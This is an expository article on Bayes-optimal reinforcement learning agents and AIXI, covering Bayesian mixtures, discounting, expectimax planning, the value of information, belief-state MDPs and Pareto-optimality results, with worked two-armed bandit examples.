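# Bayes-Optimal Agents in Unknown Environments: Guarantees, Failures and Computational Cost

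## Agents, environments and the Bayesian mixture

A Bayes-optimal agent is an idealised decision-maker that does not know which environment it is acting in. It starts with a set of candidate environments, gives each a prior probability, averages them into one composite environment, and acts to maximise expected reward in that composite. As the agent gathers experience, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the candidates that predicted the experience well. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. Its general form puts very few restrictions on the candidates, which can include environments whose workings are mostly hidden from the agent and environments where a single early mistake permanently reduces the reward it can earn.

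Sequential decision theory, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book and Bellman's 1957 book, describes how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities that govern its environment. Researchers in adaptive control, some of them using Bayesian priors, worked on systems with unknown parameters and studied when a controller comes to perform as well as one that knew the parameters from the start. In papers from 1964 and 1978, Ray Solomonoff developed a universal prior for predicting sequences from an unknown but computable source. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined decision theory with Solomonoff's prior. His *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) allowed an arbitrary set of candidate environments and an arbitrary prior.

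### The interaction loop

The agent and environment interact in discrete steps. At step k the agent takes an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept e_k, which consists of an observation o_k and a reward r_k. The history before step k is the sequence of all earlier actions and percepts, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_{k−1} e_{k−1}. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and outgoing data packets, its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

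A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the whole history and the latest action. A door may open at step 1,000 because of a button the agent pressed at step 3. Only one kind of dependence is ruled out: a percept cannot depend on actions that the agent has yet to take. Multiplying the probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

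ν(e_1 … e_k ‖ a_1 … a_k) = ν(e_1 | a_1) · ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · … · ν(e_k | a_1 e_1 … a_k)

The double bar marks the actions as inputs. The environment assigns no probabilities to them.

The theory usually assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1. The exact range matters little, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the best policy unchanged. But the rewards need to be bounded, because otherwise their sums may diverge and "the best action" may have no clear meaning. The model also treats agent and environment as separate, interacting only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that this suits a program playing chess but is often false of agents in the real world, whose computations take place inside the environment.

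Most of the reinforcement learning literature studies a much narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the observation, called the state, contains everything relevant about the past. The simplest MDP is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot-machine levers with fixed but unknown payout probabilities, which has a single state.

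An MDP is ergodic, in Hutter's sense, if there is at least one policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. A maze is ergodic if the agent can always walk back, but not if it contains a pit with no way out. Hutter (2006) remarks in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the real world is not ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible. Leike reserves "ergodic" for processes in which every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and uses "weakly communicating" where some suitable policy does so. With finitely many states, Leike's "weakly communicating" and Hutter's "ergodic" describe the same processes. Both terms require only that the agent could undo any mistake, not that it will.

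### Value and the effective horizon

If the agent has a known lifetime of m steps, the value of a policy π in an environment ν from step k onwards is the expected sum r_k + … + r_m, given the history. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrates why the whole sum matters with a series of chess games in which the only reward is a 1 at the end of each win. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very badly.

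A fixed lifetime m also causes problems, because designers often do not know m in advance and letting it grow without limit can make the agent fail. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, the agent receives nothing until it first plays action b, and if it does so at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. With lifetime m, the best plan is to wait until step m. As m goes to infinity, the agent waits forever and receives nothing, although a reward close to 1 was available. A moving window does not solve this. An agent that always looks just two steps ahead finds at every step that playing b one step later would give a slightly larger reward, so it keeps planning to play b at the next step and never does.

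Discounting removes both problems. Choose non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, … with a finite sum, and write Γ_k for the discount mass still to come, γ_k + γ_{k+1} + …. The discounted value of π in ν after a history of k − 1 steps is

V_ν^π = (1/Γ_k) · E[γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …]

The reward at step i carries the weight γ_i no matter when the agent evaluates it, so a plan that is best at one step is still best at later steps. If γ_k = 1/k² in the example above, playing b at step 2 yields 1/4 · 1/2 = 0.125, playing it at step 3 yields 1/9 · 2/3 ≈ 0.074, and every later step yields less, so the agent plays b at step 2. Dividing by Γ_k does not affect which policy is best, but it keeps values between 0 and 1. Without it, the future value of every policy in every environment would shrink to zero as k grew, and it would be trivially true that the agent's value approaches the best possible one.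 A fixed lifetime of m steps is the special case where γ_i = 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, and the value at the start is then the average reward per step.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks. For a small tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps h for which Γ_{k+h} ≤ ε · Γ_k. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of such agents, describes it as the distance the agent can plan ahead while still accounting for a proportion 1 − ε of the available return.

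Under geometric discounting, the usual choice, γ_k = γ^k for some constant γ below 1. The ratio Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k is then γ^h, which does not depend on k, so the horizon is the same at every age. With γ = 0.95 half of the remaining mass is gone after 14 steps and 99 per cent of it after 90. With γ_k = 1/k² the remaining mass is about 1/k, the ratio is about k/(k + h), and half the mass is gone only after about k further steps. Such an agent looks about 100 steps ahead at step 100 and about 10,000 steps ahead at step 10,000. Hutter's 2006 paper compares several discounts in this way, with ε = 1/2:

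| Discount γ_k | Remaining mass Γ_k | Effective horizon at step k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| γ^k | γ^k/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ), constant |
| 1/(k(k + 1)), close to 1/k² | 1/k | k |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² |

Hutter finds the third row appealing because it avoids fixing a time scale, and because people aged k years seldom seem to plan for more than about the next k years. Any constant horizon also has a practical drawback, since some task always needs a longer one. For example, five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. The self-optimising guarantees for ergodic MDPs depend on a growing horizon.

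### The mixture and its posterior weights

The environment class M is the finite or countable set of environments that the agent considers possible. The standard guarantees depend on the substantive assumption that the true environment, μ, belongs to M. Statisticians call this the realisable case.

The agent gives each ν in M a prior weight w_ν greater than zero, with the weights summing to 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average:

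ξ(e_1 … e_k ‖ a_1 … a_k) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1 … e_k ‖ a_1 … a_k)

This is again an environment, since it gives a probability for every percept after every history, and so a policy has a value in ξ just as it has in any member of the class. After k steps the posterior weight of ν is

w_ν · ν(e_1 … e_k ‖ a_1 … a_k) / ξ(e_1 … e_k ‖ a_1 … a_k)

which is Bayes' rule: the prior weight, multiplied by how probable ν made the percepts, and rescaled so that the weights sum to 1 again. The mixture's prediction for the next percept is the average of the members' predictions under these posterior weights. Values behave in the same way. The value of a fixed policy in ξ is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the members of M.

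Suppose there are two levers and two candidate environments, A and B, each with prior weight 0.5. The first lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, and the second gives the same reward with probability 0.5 in both. The agent pulls the first lever and receives a reward. The mixture probability of this was 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6, so the posterior weight of A is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and that of B is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The policy of always pulling the first lever now has a value of 2/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 · 0.4 ≈ 0.67 in the mixture, compared with 0.5 for always pulling the second. If the agent pulls the first lever again and receives no reward, the weight of A falls to (2/3 · 0.2)/(1/3) = 0.4 and that of B rises to 0.6.

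What the agent learns depends on its actions. If it had pulled the second lever instead, both environments would have given the result the same probability, and the weights would have stayed at 0.5.

The example also shows why the theory must allow environments with memory even when every candidate is simple. The first lever has a fixed payout probability in both A and B. In the mixture, that probability rose from 0.6 to 0.67 after one success, because the success was evidence about which candidate is true. Hutter notes that a mixture of MDPs is generally not an MDP, so the best policy for it has to depend on the whole history.

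A deterministic candidate drops to weight zero at the first percept it did not predict, whereas a random one only loses weight. Hutter's 2002 paper proves that when the percepts come from the true environment μ, the ratio of ξ's probability for the history to μ's converges to a finite number with probability 1. The posterior weight of μ is w_μ divided by this ratio, so it stays above some positive level whether μ is deterministic or random. It need not approach 1, because another candidate that agrees with μ about the consequences of everything the agent actually does never loses weight relative to μ.

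### AIXI

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. An environment ν is simpler if it has a lower Kolmogorov complexity K(ν), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of ν on a fixed universal Turing machine. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a description of that computer. The prior weight of ν is about 2^(−K(ν)), so every additional bit halves it, and an environment that needs 120 bits starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that needs 100. Hutter justifies this choice by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest theory consistent with the observations. Using a different universal machine changes K by at most an additive constant, but that constant can be large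 enough to change the agent's behaviour.

These weights sum to at most 1, and may sum to less. The machine accepts only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. If its input is a sequence of fair coin flips, the sequence begins with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). No sequence can begin with two different programs, so the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. The weights can sum to less than 1 because some sequences never form a valid program, and because K depends only on the shortest program for each environment.

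The predictions lose probability in a second way. Some programs produce a few percepts and then run forever without producing another. Their weight drops out at that point, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, which makes ξ a "semimeasure" rather than a full probability distribution. Hutter regards the defect as acceptable and correctable. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale the predictions. Leike describes another, which is to remove all programs with finite output and divide by the remaining weight.

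The case for this prior comes from results on prediction. Solomonoff proved that if a computable distribution μ generates a binary sequence, the expected squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time, stay below ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, this bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the differences tend to zero and the predictions become accurate. Hutter extends this convergence to agents, but only for the actions the agent takes.

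The class is so large that assuming it contains the true environment seems to assume little. Leike argues that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable in their current form, and that there is no evidence of anything incomputable in the physical universe. The mixture can still predict well when the assumption is false. For example, a coin whose probability of heads is an incomputable number lies outside the class, but the class contains coins with every rational bias, including biases arbitrarily close to the true one. The fraction of tosses on which the mixture's next-step predictions go wrong therefore tends to zero. The assumption is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents. AIXI is incomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not in general a computable environment, and the first AIXI may give that world no weight. Leike's thesis constructs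 a different class that is large enough to include Bayesian agents that reason over that same class.

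## How the Bayes-optimal policy chooses actions

The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. The agent knows ξ, so it can calculate the probability of every percept after any history and action. It can therefore plan backwards from the end of its lifetime.

### The expectimax formula

Suppose the agent has a lifetime of m steps. Write V*(h) for the highest expected sum of remaining rewards after a history h. After step m nothing remains, so V* is 0. At every earlier point

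V*(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h a) · [r + V*(h a e)]

where r is the reward in the percept e, and h a e is the history with the new action and percept added. The sum averages over the percepts that may follow the action a, and the maximum selects the action with the best average. Hutter derives the recursion for an agent that knows its environment μ, and then puts ξ in the place of μ. Substituting the formula into itself until the end of the lifetime gives the action at step k in a single expression:

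a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_k … e_m | h, a_k … a_m)

Here "argmax" means the action that attains the maximum. The procedure is called expectimax, and it can be drawn as a tree whose branches alternate between actions and percepts. With finitely many actions and percepts, the tree is finite, so a best action always exists, but the tree's size grows exponentially with the lifetime. If several actions tie, the agent can use any fixed rule to pick one, so there is always a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy. For a discounting agent, each reward r_i is multiplied by its weight γ_i and m goes to infinity.

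The maxima and sums must alternate in the order the events happen. The agent chooses a_{k+1} after it has seen e_k, so the maximum over a_{k+1} goes to the right of the sum over e_k, and the chosen action can differ for each percept. Putting all the maxima on the left would commit the agent to a fixed list of actions regardless of what it saw, while putting them all on the right would let it choose actions using percepts it had not yet received.

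### A known arm and an unknown arm

In the term V*(h a e), the history includes the percept e. From that point on, the mixture predicts using the posterior weights the agent would have after seeing e, so each branch of the tree has its own posterior. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, write that the optimal policy must "plan through its own learning". An action that earns little now can still have a high value if its result would help the agent choose better later.

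For example, an agent may have to choose between two slot-machine arms at each step. The known arm always pays 0.6. The unknown arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives each possibility a prior weight of 1/2. One pull of the unknown arm reveals which is true.

With a lifetime of 1, the known arm earns 0.6 and the unknown arm is expected to earn 0.5, so the agent pulls the known arm.

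When the lifetime is 2 and the agent starts with the unknown arm, it has a 1/2 chance of receiving 1. It then knows that the arm always pays and pulls it again, for a total of 2. Otherwise it receives 0, switches to the known arm, and ends with 0.6. The expected total is 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 0.6 = 1.3. If the agent starts with the known arm, it receives 0.6 and learns nothing. It then faces the lifetime-1 problem with its original beliefs, where the best choice is worth 0.6, so the total is 1.2. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries the unknown arm first.

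For a longer lifetime m, the same calculation gives an expected total reward of 1/2 · m + 1/2 · 0.6(m − 1) = 0.8m − 0.3 for trying the unknown arm immediately, compared with 0.6m for never trying it. Delaying the trial does not help, because each step of delay leaves one fewer step in which to use the result.

Under geometric discounting with normalised values, pulling the known arm forever is worth 0.6. If the unknown arm gives a reward, pulling it forever is worth 1. If it does not, the agent gets nothing at the first step and 0.6 at every later step, which is worth 0.6γ. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.3γ, which is more than 0.6 when γ exceeds 1/3. At γ = 0.9, trying it is worth 0.77, so the agent tries it. At γ = 0.2, trying it is worth 0.56, so the agent pulls the known arm, learns nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step.

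The calculation does not reward exploration as such. Leike often treats the Bayes-optimal policy as exploiting what the agent already knows, but acknowledges that this is inaccurate because the policy explores when exploring is Bayes-optimal.

### The value of information

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the best return the agent can expect given what it has learned, minus the best return it could expect from the same physical state with its initial beliefs. In the example with lifetime 2, the last step is worth 0.6 under the initial beliefs. If the unknown arm gives a reward on the first step, the last step is worth 1, so the information is worth 0.4. If it gives no reward, the agent pulls the known arm, as it would have done anyway, so the last step is still worth 0.6 and the information is worth nothing. On average, the information is worth 0.2. Trying the unknown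 arm lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.1, so the net gain is 0.1, which is the difference between 1.3 and 1.2.

A particular piece of information can have a negative value under this definition because it is bad news. Suppose one step is left, the known arm pays 0.4, and the agent initially values the unknown arm at 0.5. Learning that the unknown arm is empty lowers the value of the last step from 0.5 to 0.4, while learning that it pays raises the value to 1. The average is 0.7, so the expected value of the information is still positive.

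This holds generally for free information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) restates a result, credited to Howard (1966), that if a question changes what the agent knows but not its available actions or their payoffs, the answer cannot on average lower the value of acting optimally. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The paper adds that information does not benefit an agent whose policy cannot adapt to it. In the two-step example with the known arm at 0.6, the four fixed sequences of pulls have expected rewards of 1.2 (known arm twice), 1.1 (each arm once, in either order) and 1.0 (unknown arm twice). The agent reaches an expected 1.3 only by letting its second action depend on the first result.

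Other designs add a term for information to the reward. In active inference, a theory of action and learning, an agent scores an action by its expected reward plus the information it expects to gain. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, point out that adding the two requires an exchange rate between reward and nats, the theory's unit of information, and that the core theory does not specify one. Expectimax needs no exchange rate because it measures information by the extra reward the agent can earn with it.

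Other estimates take less computation and are still in units of reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a method by Dearden and colleagues that adds an action's "value of perfect information" to its expected return. This is the average improvement the agent would make if it learned the action's true value and could switch to a better choice. The survey describes it as an upper bound on the one-step benefit of exploring. For the unknown arm with lifetime 1, it is 1/2 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. The arm's score is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which exceeds 0.6, so the agent pulls the unknown arm. Expectimax correctly values the information at zero here, because the agent has no later step in which to use it.

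### Why ignorance has a cost

The comparison between an agent that knows its environment and one that does not rests on two properties of value, which Hutter proves for any environment class. The first is that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the environment. "Fixed" means that the policy is the same whatever the prior weights are. It may still respond to percepts. The value of such a policy π in ξ is

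V_ξ^π = Σ (r_1 + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1 … e_m ‖ a_1 … a_m)

where the sum runs over all sequences of percepts and π supplies the actions. Replacing ξ by Σ_ν w_ν · ν and exchanging the order of the sums gives

V_ξ^π = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π

The other property is that the optimal value is convex. Let π_ξ be the Bayes-optimal policy and V*_ν the value of the best policy for ν. Then

V*_ξ = V_ξ^{π_ξ} = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^{π_ξ} ≤ Σ_ν w_ν · V*_ν

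The second equality follows from linearity. The inequality holds because no policy has a higher value in ν than the optimal policy for ν. The same argument, applied to a mixture of two mixtures, shows that the optimal value is a convex function of the prior weights. Linearity and convexity also hold for discounted values after any history, with posterior weights in place of prior weights.

In the two-step example, let p be the probability that the unknown arm pays. Pulling the known arm twice is worth 1.2 for every p. Trying the unknown arm and then choosing the better one is worth 2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 1.4p. Both values are linear in p, so the optimal value, which is the larger of the two, is convex, with a bend at p = 3/7. The 2016 survey reports that optimal values have this piecewise-linear shape in finite-horizon planning with partly hidden states, so a program can store the value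 function as a list of linear pieces. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses the convexity of the optimal value to guide deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks approximate the value function.

Now suppose someone tells the agent at the start whether the unknown arm pays. The agent then earns 2 if the arm pays and 1.2 if it does not, which averages 1.6 at p = 1/2. Without this information, the Bayes-optimal agent expects 1.3. The gap of 0.3 arises because half the time the unknown arm does not pay, and the uninformed agent loses 0.6 by trying it. The gap is the same for any lifetime m of two steps or more, since the informed agent expects 0.8m and the Bayes-optimal agent expects 0.8m − 0.3.

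In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) call a policy's expected shortfall against an informed agent its Bayesian regret. They show that this regret equals the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy plus the policy's expected shortfall against the Bayes-optimal policy. For pulling the known arm twice, this is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Better planning can recover only the 0.1, because no agent that starts with these beliefs can avoid the 0.3.

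These figures are all averages over the prior. If the unknown arm is empty, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 0.6 in two steps, half of what it would have earned by choosing the known arm both times. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out that a Bayes-optimal policy need not be optimal for the true environment. The policy is optimal on average over environments drawn from the prior.

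### Three decision rules compared

An agent can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and still not act Bayes-optimally. It might instead use a simpler rule, such as following the best policy for the environment with the highest posterior weight, or maximising only the next expected reward. The table shows the expected reward from each rule in the example. The two environments have equal prior weights, so acting on the most probable one requires a tie-break, and the table includes both choices.

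| Rule | Lifetime 1 | Lifetime 2 | Lifetime 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable environment, tie broken towards "pays" | 0.5 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| Most probable environment, tie broken towards "empty" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Maximise the next expected reward | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.6 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| Informed agent, for comparison | 0.8 | 1.6 | 80 |

Acting on the most probable environment ignores both the size of the payoffs and the remaining time. An agent that follows this rule pulls the unknown arm whenever p is above 1/2. At p = 0.55 and lifetime 1, it expects 0.55 when it could get 0.6. At p = 0.49, it never tries the arm, even with a lifetime of 100. Thompson sampling follows the best policy for an environment drawn at random from the posterior, so it sometimes acts on less probable environments. An agent that maximises the next expected reward takes payoffs into account,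 but it pulls the unknown arm only if p is above 0.6, regardless of the remaining time.

The Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm when p is above 3/(2m + 3), where m is the lifetime. This threshold is 0.6 at lifetime 1, about 0.43 at lifetime 2 and about 0.015 at lifetime 100. If p is 0.1 and the lifetime is 100, trying the unknown arm has an expected return of 0.1 · 100 + 0.9 · 59.4 = 63.46. An agent following either of the other rules stays with the known arm and earns 60.

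Looking further ahead does not help if the agent leaves its posterior fixed while planning. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) considers the policy that is optimal for the "mean MDP", whose probabilities are the current posterior averages. In the mean MDP of the example, the unknown arm pays 0.5 on average at every step, however often the agent pulls it, so the known arm looks better over any lifetime. The paper uses the value of this policy as a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value and the informed agent's value as an upper bound. With lifetime 2, the bounds are 1.2 and 1.6, and the Bayes-optimal value is 1.3.

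### Planning over belief states

Each of the example's two environments is a Markov decision process with a single state, but their mixture is not, like the earlier mixture of the two levers. Suppose the agent pulls the unknown arm, receives 1, and then pulls the known arm. The mixture now assigns probability 1 to the unknown arm paying. If the agent had pulled the known arm both times, that probability would be 1/2, even though both histories end with the same action and percept.

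The process becomes Markov again if the state includes what the agent believes. A belief state is the agent's current posterior together with whatever it observes of the environment's state. The example has three belief states. In "untried", the unknown arm has probability 1/2 of paying. In "pays" and "empty", the agent knows whether it pays.

| Belief state | Action | Reward | Next belief state |
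|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | Known arm | 0.6 | Untried |
| Untried | Unknown arm | 1 or 0, each with probability 1/2 | Pays after a 1, empty after a 0 |
| Pays | Known arm | 0.6 | Pays |
| Pays | Unknown arm | 1 | Pays |
| Empty | Known arm | 0.6 | Empty |
| Empty | Unknown arm | 0 | Empty |

This is an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, so standard planning methods apply. The agent's uncertainty about the environment has become randomness in the transition out of "untried". Under geometric discounting, "pays" has value 1 and "empty" has value 0.6, so pulling the unknown arm in "untried" has value (1 − γ) · 0.5 + γ · 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.3γ, as before.

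The construction works for any class of MDPs. The belief state determines the probability of each percept, which is an average under the posterior. Once the percept arrives, Bayes' rule determines the next belief state, so nothing earlier in the history matters. The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Lidayan and colleagues trace to Bellman and Kalaba (1959). They point out that a reinforcement-learning algorithm is a policy in this process, since it maps what the agent has seen so far to an action, and that the Bayes-optimal policy is the algorithm with the highest expected return during learning. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a guaranteed reward. It can also give up some reward to travel to a nearby bush, which has better food in 10 per cent of cases. If γ is large enough, the best plan is to inspect the bush and, if it is empty, return to the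 weed and stay there.

An agent can often store its belief state compactly. If it knows nothing about an MDP's transition probabilities, it can use a Dirichlet prior, which represents its beliefs as a count for each combination of state, action and next state. The predicted probability of a transition is its share of the counts for that state and action. If an action in some state has counts of 3 and 1 for its two outcomes, the first outcome has probability 3/4. If that outcome then occurs once more, its probability rises to 4/5. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the order of past transitions is irrelevant here, so the counts can replace the full history.

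In general environments, however, the posterior weights and the latest observation are not enough, because predictions may depend on anything in the past. Hutter takes the complete history as the state, so the Bellman equations of ordinary planning formally apply. But each complete history occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, so the agent never revisits a state.

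## What Bayes-optimality guarantees in every environment class

A Bayes-optimal agent usually earns less reward than an agent that knows the true environment, but some guarantees hold for it in every environment class. The most basic is that no policy π has a higher prior-weighted average value, Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^π, than the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ. This follows from the definition of π_ξ by linearity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's optimality in this sense. The guarantee doesn't depend on the true environment, so it holds even if that environment is not in the class.

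### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. A policy that is not Pareto-optimal is wasteful, because the agent could switch to a better one without doing worse in any environment. Hutter (2002) proved that the Bayes-optimal policy π_ξ is always Pareto-optimal.

Suppose that some policy π′ matched π_ξ everywhere and beat it in one environment. Multiply each environment's values by its prior weight and add them up. Each term for π′ is at least as large as the corresponding term for π_ξ, and one is strictly larger, which gives

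Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^{π′} > Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν^{π_ξ}

By linearity, the left side is the value of π′ in the mixture and the right side is the value of π_ξ. But π_ξ has the highest value in the mixture, so π′ cannot exist.

The proof requires every weight to be positive. Suppose the known arm gives no reward, and the agent assigns zero weight to the possibility that the unknown arm gives any. Both arms have an expected reward of zero, so the tie-breaking rule might make the agent pull the known arm forever. Trying the unknown arm would lose no reward if that arm gave none and would gain some if it did, so the agent's policy is not Pareto-optimal. Any positive weight on the possibility that the unknown arm gives reward would break the tie.

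In a small class, Pareto optimality can exclude most policies. In the two-step example where the known arm pays 0.6, there are six deterministic policies:

| Policy | Total if the unknown arm pays | Total if it is empty | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unknown arm, then the better arm | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Known arm, then unknown arm | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
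| Unknown arm, then known arm | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Unknown arm twice | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Unknown arm, then the worse arm | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The policy in the second row matches or beats each of the last four in both environments, so none of those four is Pareto-optimal. The policies in the first two rows are Pareto-optimal, because each earns more than the other in one environment. The agent needs the prior to choose between them. The second policy has the higher expected reward when the prior probability that the arm pays is above 3/7.

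Hutter extends the theorem to discounted values from any history onwards. The proof then uses posterior weights, and the comparison covers the environments that the history has not ruled out.

### Balanced Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality does not exclude a rival policy that does much better in many environments and slightly worse in one. Hutter therefore proved a more demanding property, balanced Pareto optimality. For a rival policy π′, write Δ_ν = V_ν^{π_ξ} − V_ν^{π′} for the amount by which the rival falls short in ν. This is negative where the rival does better. Then

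Σ_ν w_ν · Δ_ν ≥ 0

because the sum equals V_ξ^{π_ξ} − V_ξ^{π′}, and no policy has a higher value in the mixture than π_ξ. In other words, the rival's weighted gains never exceed its weighted losses.

In the two-step example with equal weights, the policy that pulls the known arm twice yields 0.1 less expected reward than the Bayes-optimal policy. If the unknown arm gives a reward, this policy yields 0.8 less, a weighted loss of 0.4. If the unknown arm gives nothing, this policy yields 0.6 more, a weighted gain of 0.3.

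If a rival loses in only one environment λ, its gain in another environment η is at most its loss in λ times w_λ/w_η. At equal weights, this limits the rival's gain in "empty" to 0.8, and the actual gain is 0.6. If the weight of "pays" rises to 0.9, the limit becomes 9 · 0.8 = 7.2, which excludes nothing because no policy can earn that much in two steps.

AIXI's weights halve with each additional bit of complexity, so the limit is stricter in simpler environments. Suppose a rival loses 0.01 in a single 100-bit environment. It can then gain at most 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001, in a 90-bit environment. In a 110-bit environment the limit is 10.24, which has no effect because normalised values never exceed 1. A rival can therefore do far better than AIXI in a complex environment in return for a tiny loss in a simpler one.

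A policy satisfies the balanced inequality against every rival exactly when it has the highest prior-weighted value. This property is therefore equivalent to the first guarantee and depends just as much on the prior. Leike points out that it is also equivalent to maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence, a score that averages an agent's value over all computable environments.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

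The next guarantee concerns prediction, and it requires the true environment μ to belong to the class. Let the agent follow any policy π in μ. As the history h grows, with probability 1,

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0

A Bayes-optimal agent's estimate of what its own policy will earn becomes accurate, a property called on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a version in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where the difference between the estimated and true values tends to zero on average over histories. Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability 1.

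The proof relies on the mixture ξ containing μ with weight w_μ. For any policy, the probability of every event under ξ is therefore at least w_μ times its probability under μ, so any event that is possible in μ is also possible in ξ. This implies that the two forecasts of the whole future merge as the history grows, meaning that their total variation distance, the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event, tends to zero. Normalised value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the values of π in ξ and in μ differ by at most this distance.

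The theorem holds for both good and bad policies, and it extends beyond Bayesian mixtures. Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that predicts with a single environment at a time. The agent chooses the environment that minimises the sum of the environment's complexity and the number of bits needed to encode the percepts using that environment.

But accurate predictions about one's own policy do not make the policy good. The agent with γ = 0.2, which always pulls the known arm, correctly estimates its own value as 0.6 from the start. Its estimate of the value of always pulling the unknown arm stays at 0.5. If that arm pays, the true value is 1, but the agent never receives evidence of this.

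In his 2003 paper, Hutter examined what else would be needed for AIXI's actions to approach those of an informed agent. When two actions have nearly equal values, a very small error can change which one ranks higher, but this is mostly harmless because the wrong action is then only slightly worse. The more serious difficulty is that the predictions must also become accurate for actions the agent does not take. Hutter calls an environment "uniform" if the error for every alternative action is at most a constant multiple of the error for the action taken, and he concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform. The two-armed example is not uniform, because the error is zero for the known arm and 0.5 for the unknown arm, and no multiple of zero reaches 0.5.

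### When every policy is Pareto-optimal

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent to be optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that every policy, including one that always repeats the same action, meets this condition in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof is by contradiction. Take any deterministic policy π, and suppose that a rival π′ matches it in every computable environment and beats it in at least one. The two policies must then act differently somewhere. Find a shortest history h′ that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions, at a point where rewards still count. Call the step of this choice k, and build an environment μ as follows:

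1. For the first k − 1 steps, μ returns the percepts in h′, regardless of the agent's actions.
2. If the action at step k is the one that π chooses after h′, μ gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on.
3. If the action at step k is any other, μ gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on.

Both policies receive the same rewards up to step k − 1. From step k onwards, π receives 1 at each step and π′ receives 0, so the normalised value of π in μ is higher by Γ_k/Γ_1. For example, if the policies first differ at step 3 and the discount is geometric with γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.81. So π′ does not match π in μ, which contradicts the assumption.

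The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because a program for μ needs only the finite list of percepts in h′ and one action. The class of all computable environments therefore contains such a μ for every pair of policies that differ in value somewhere. Leike's thesis extends the argument to policies that choose actions at random, where μ rewards an action that π takes with higher probability than π′ does.

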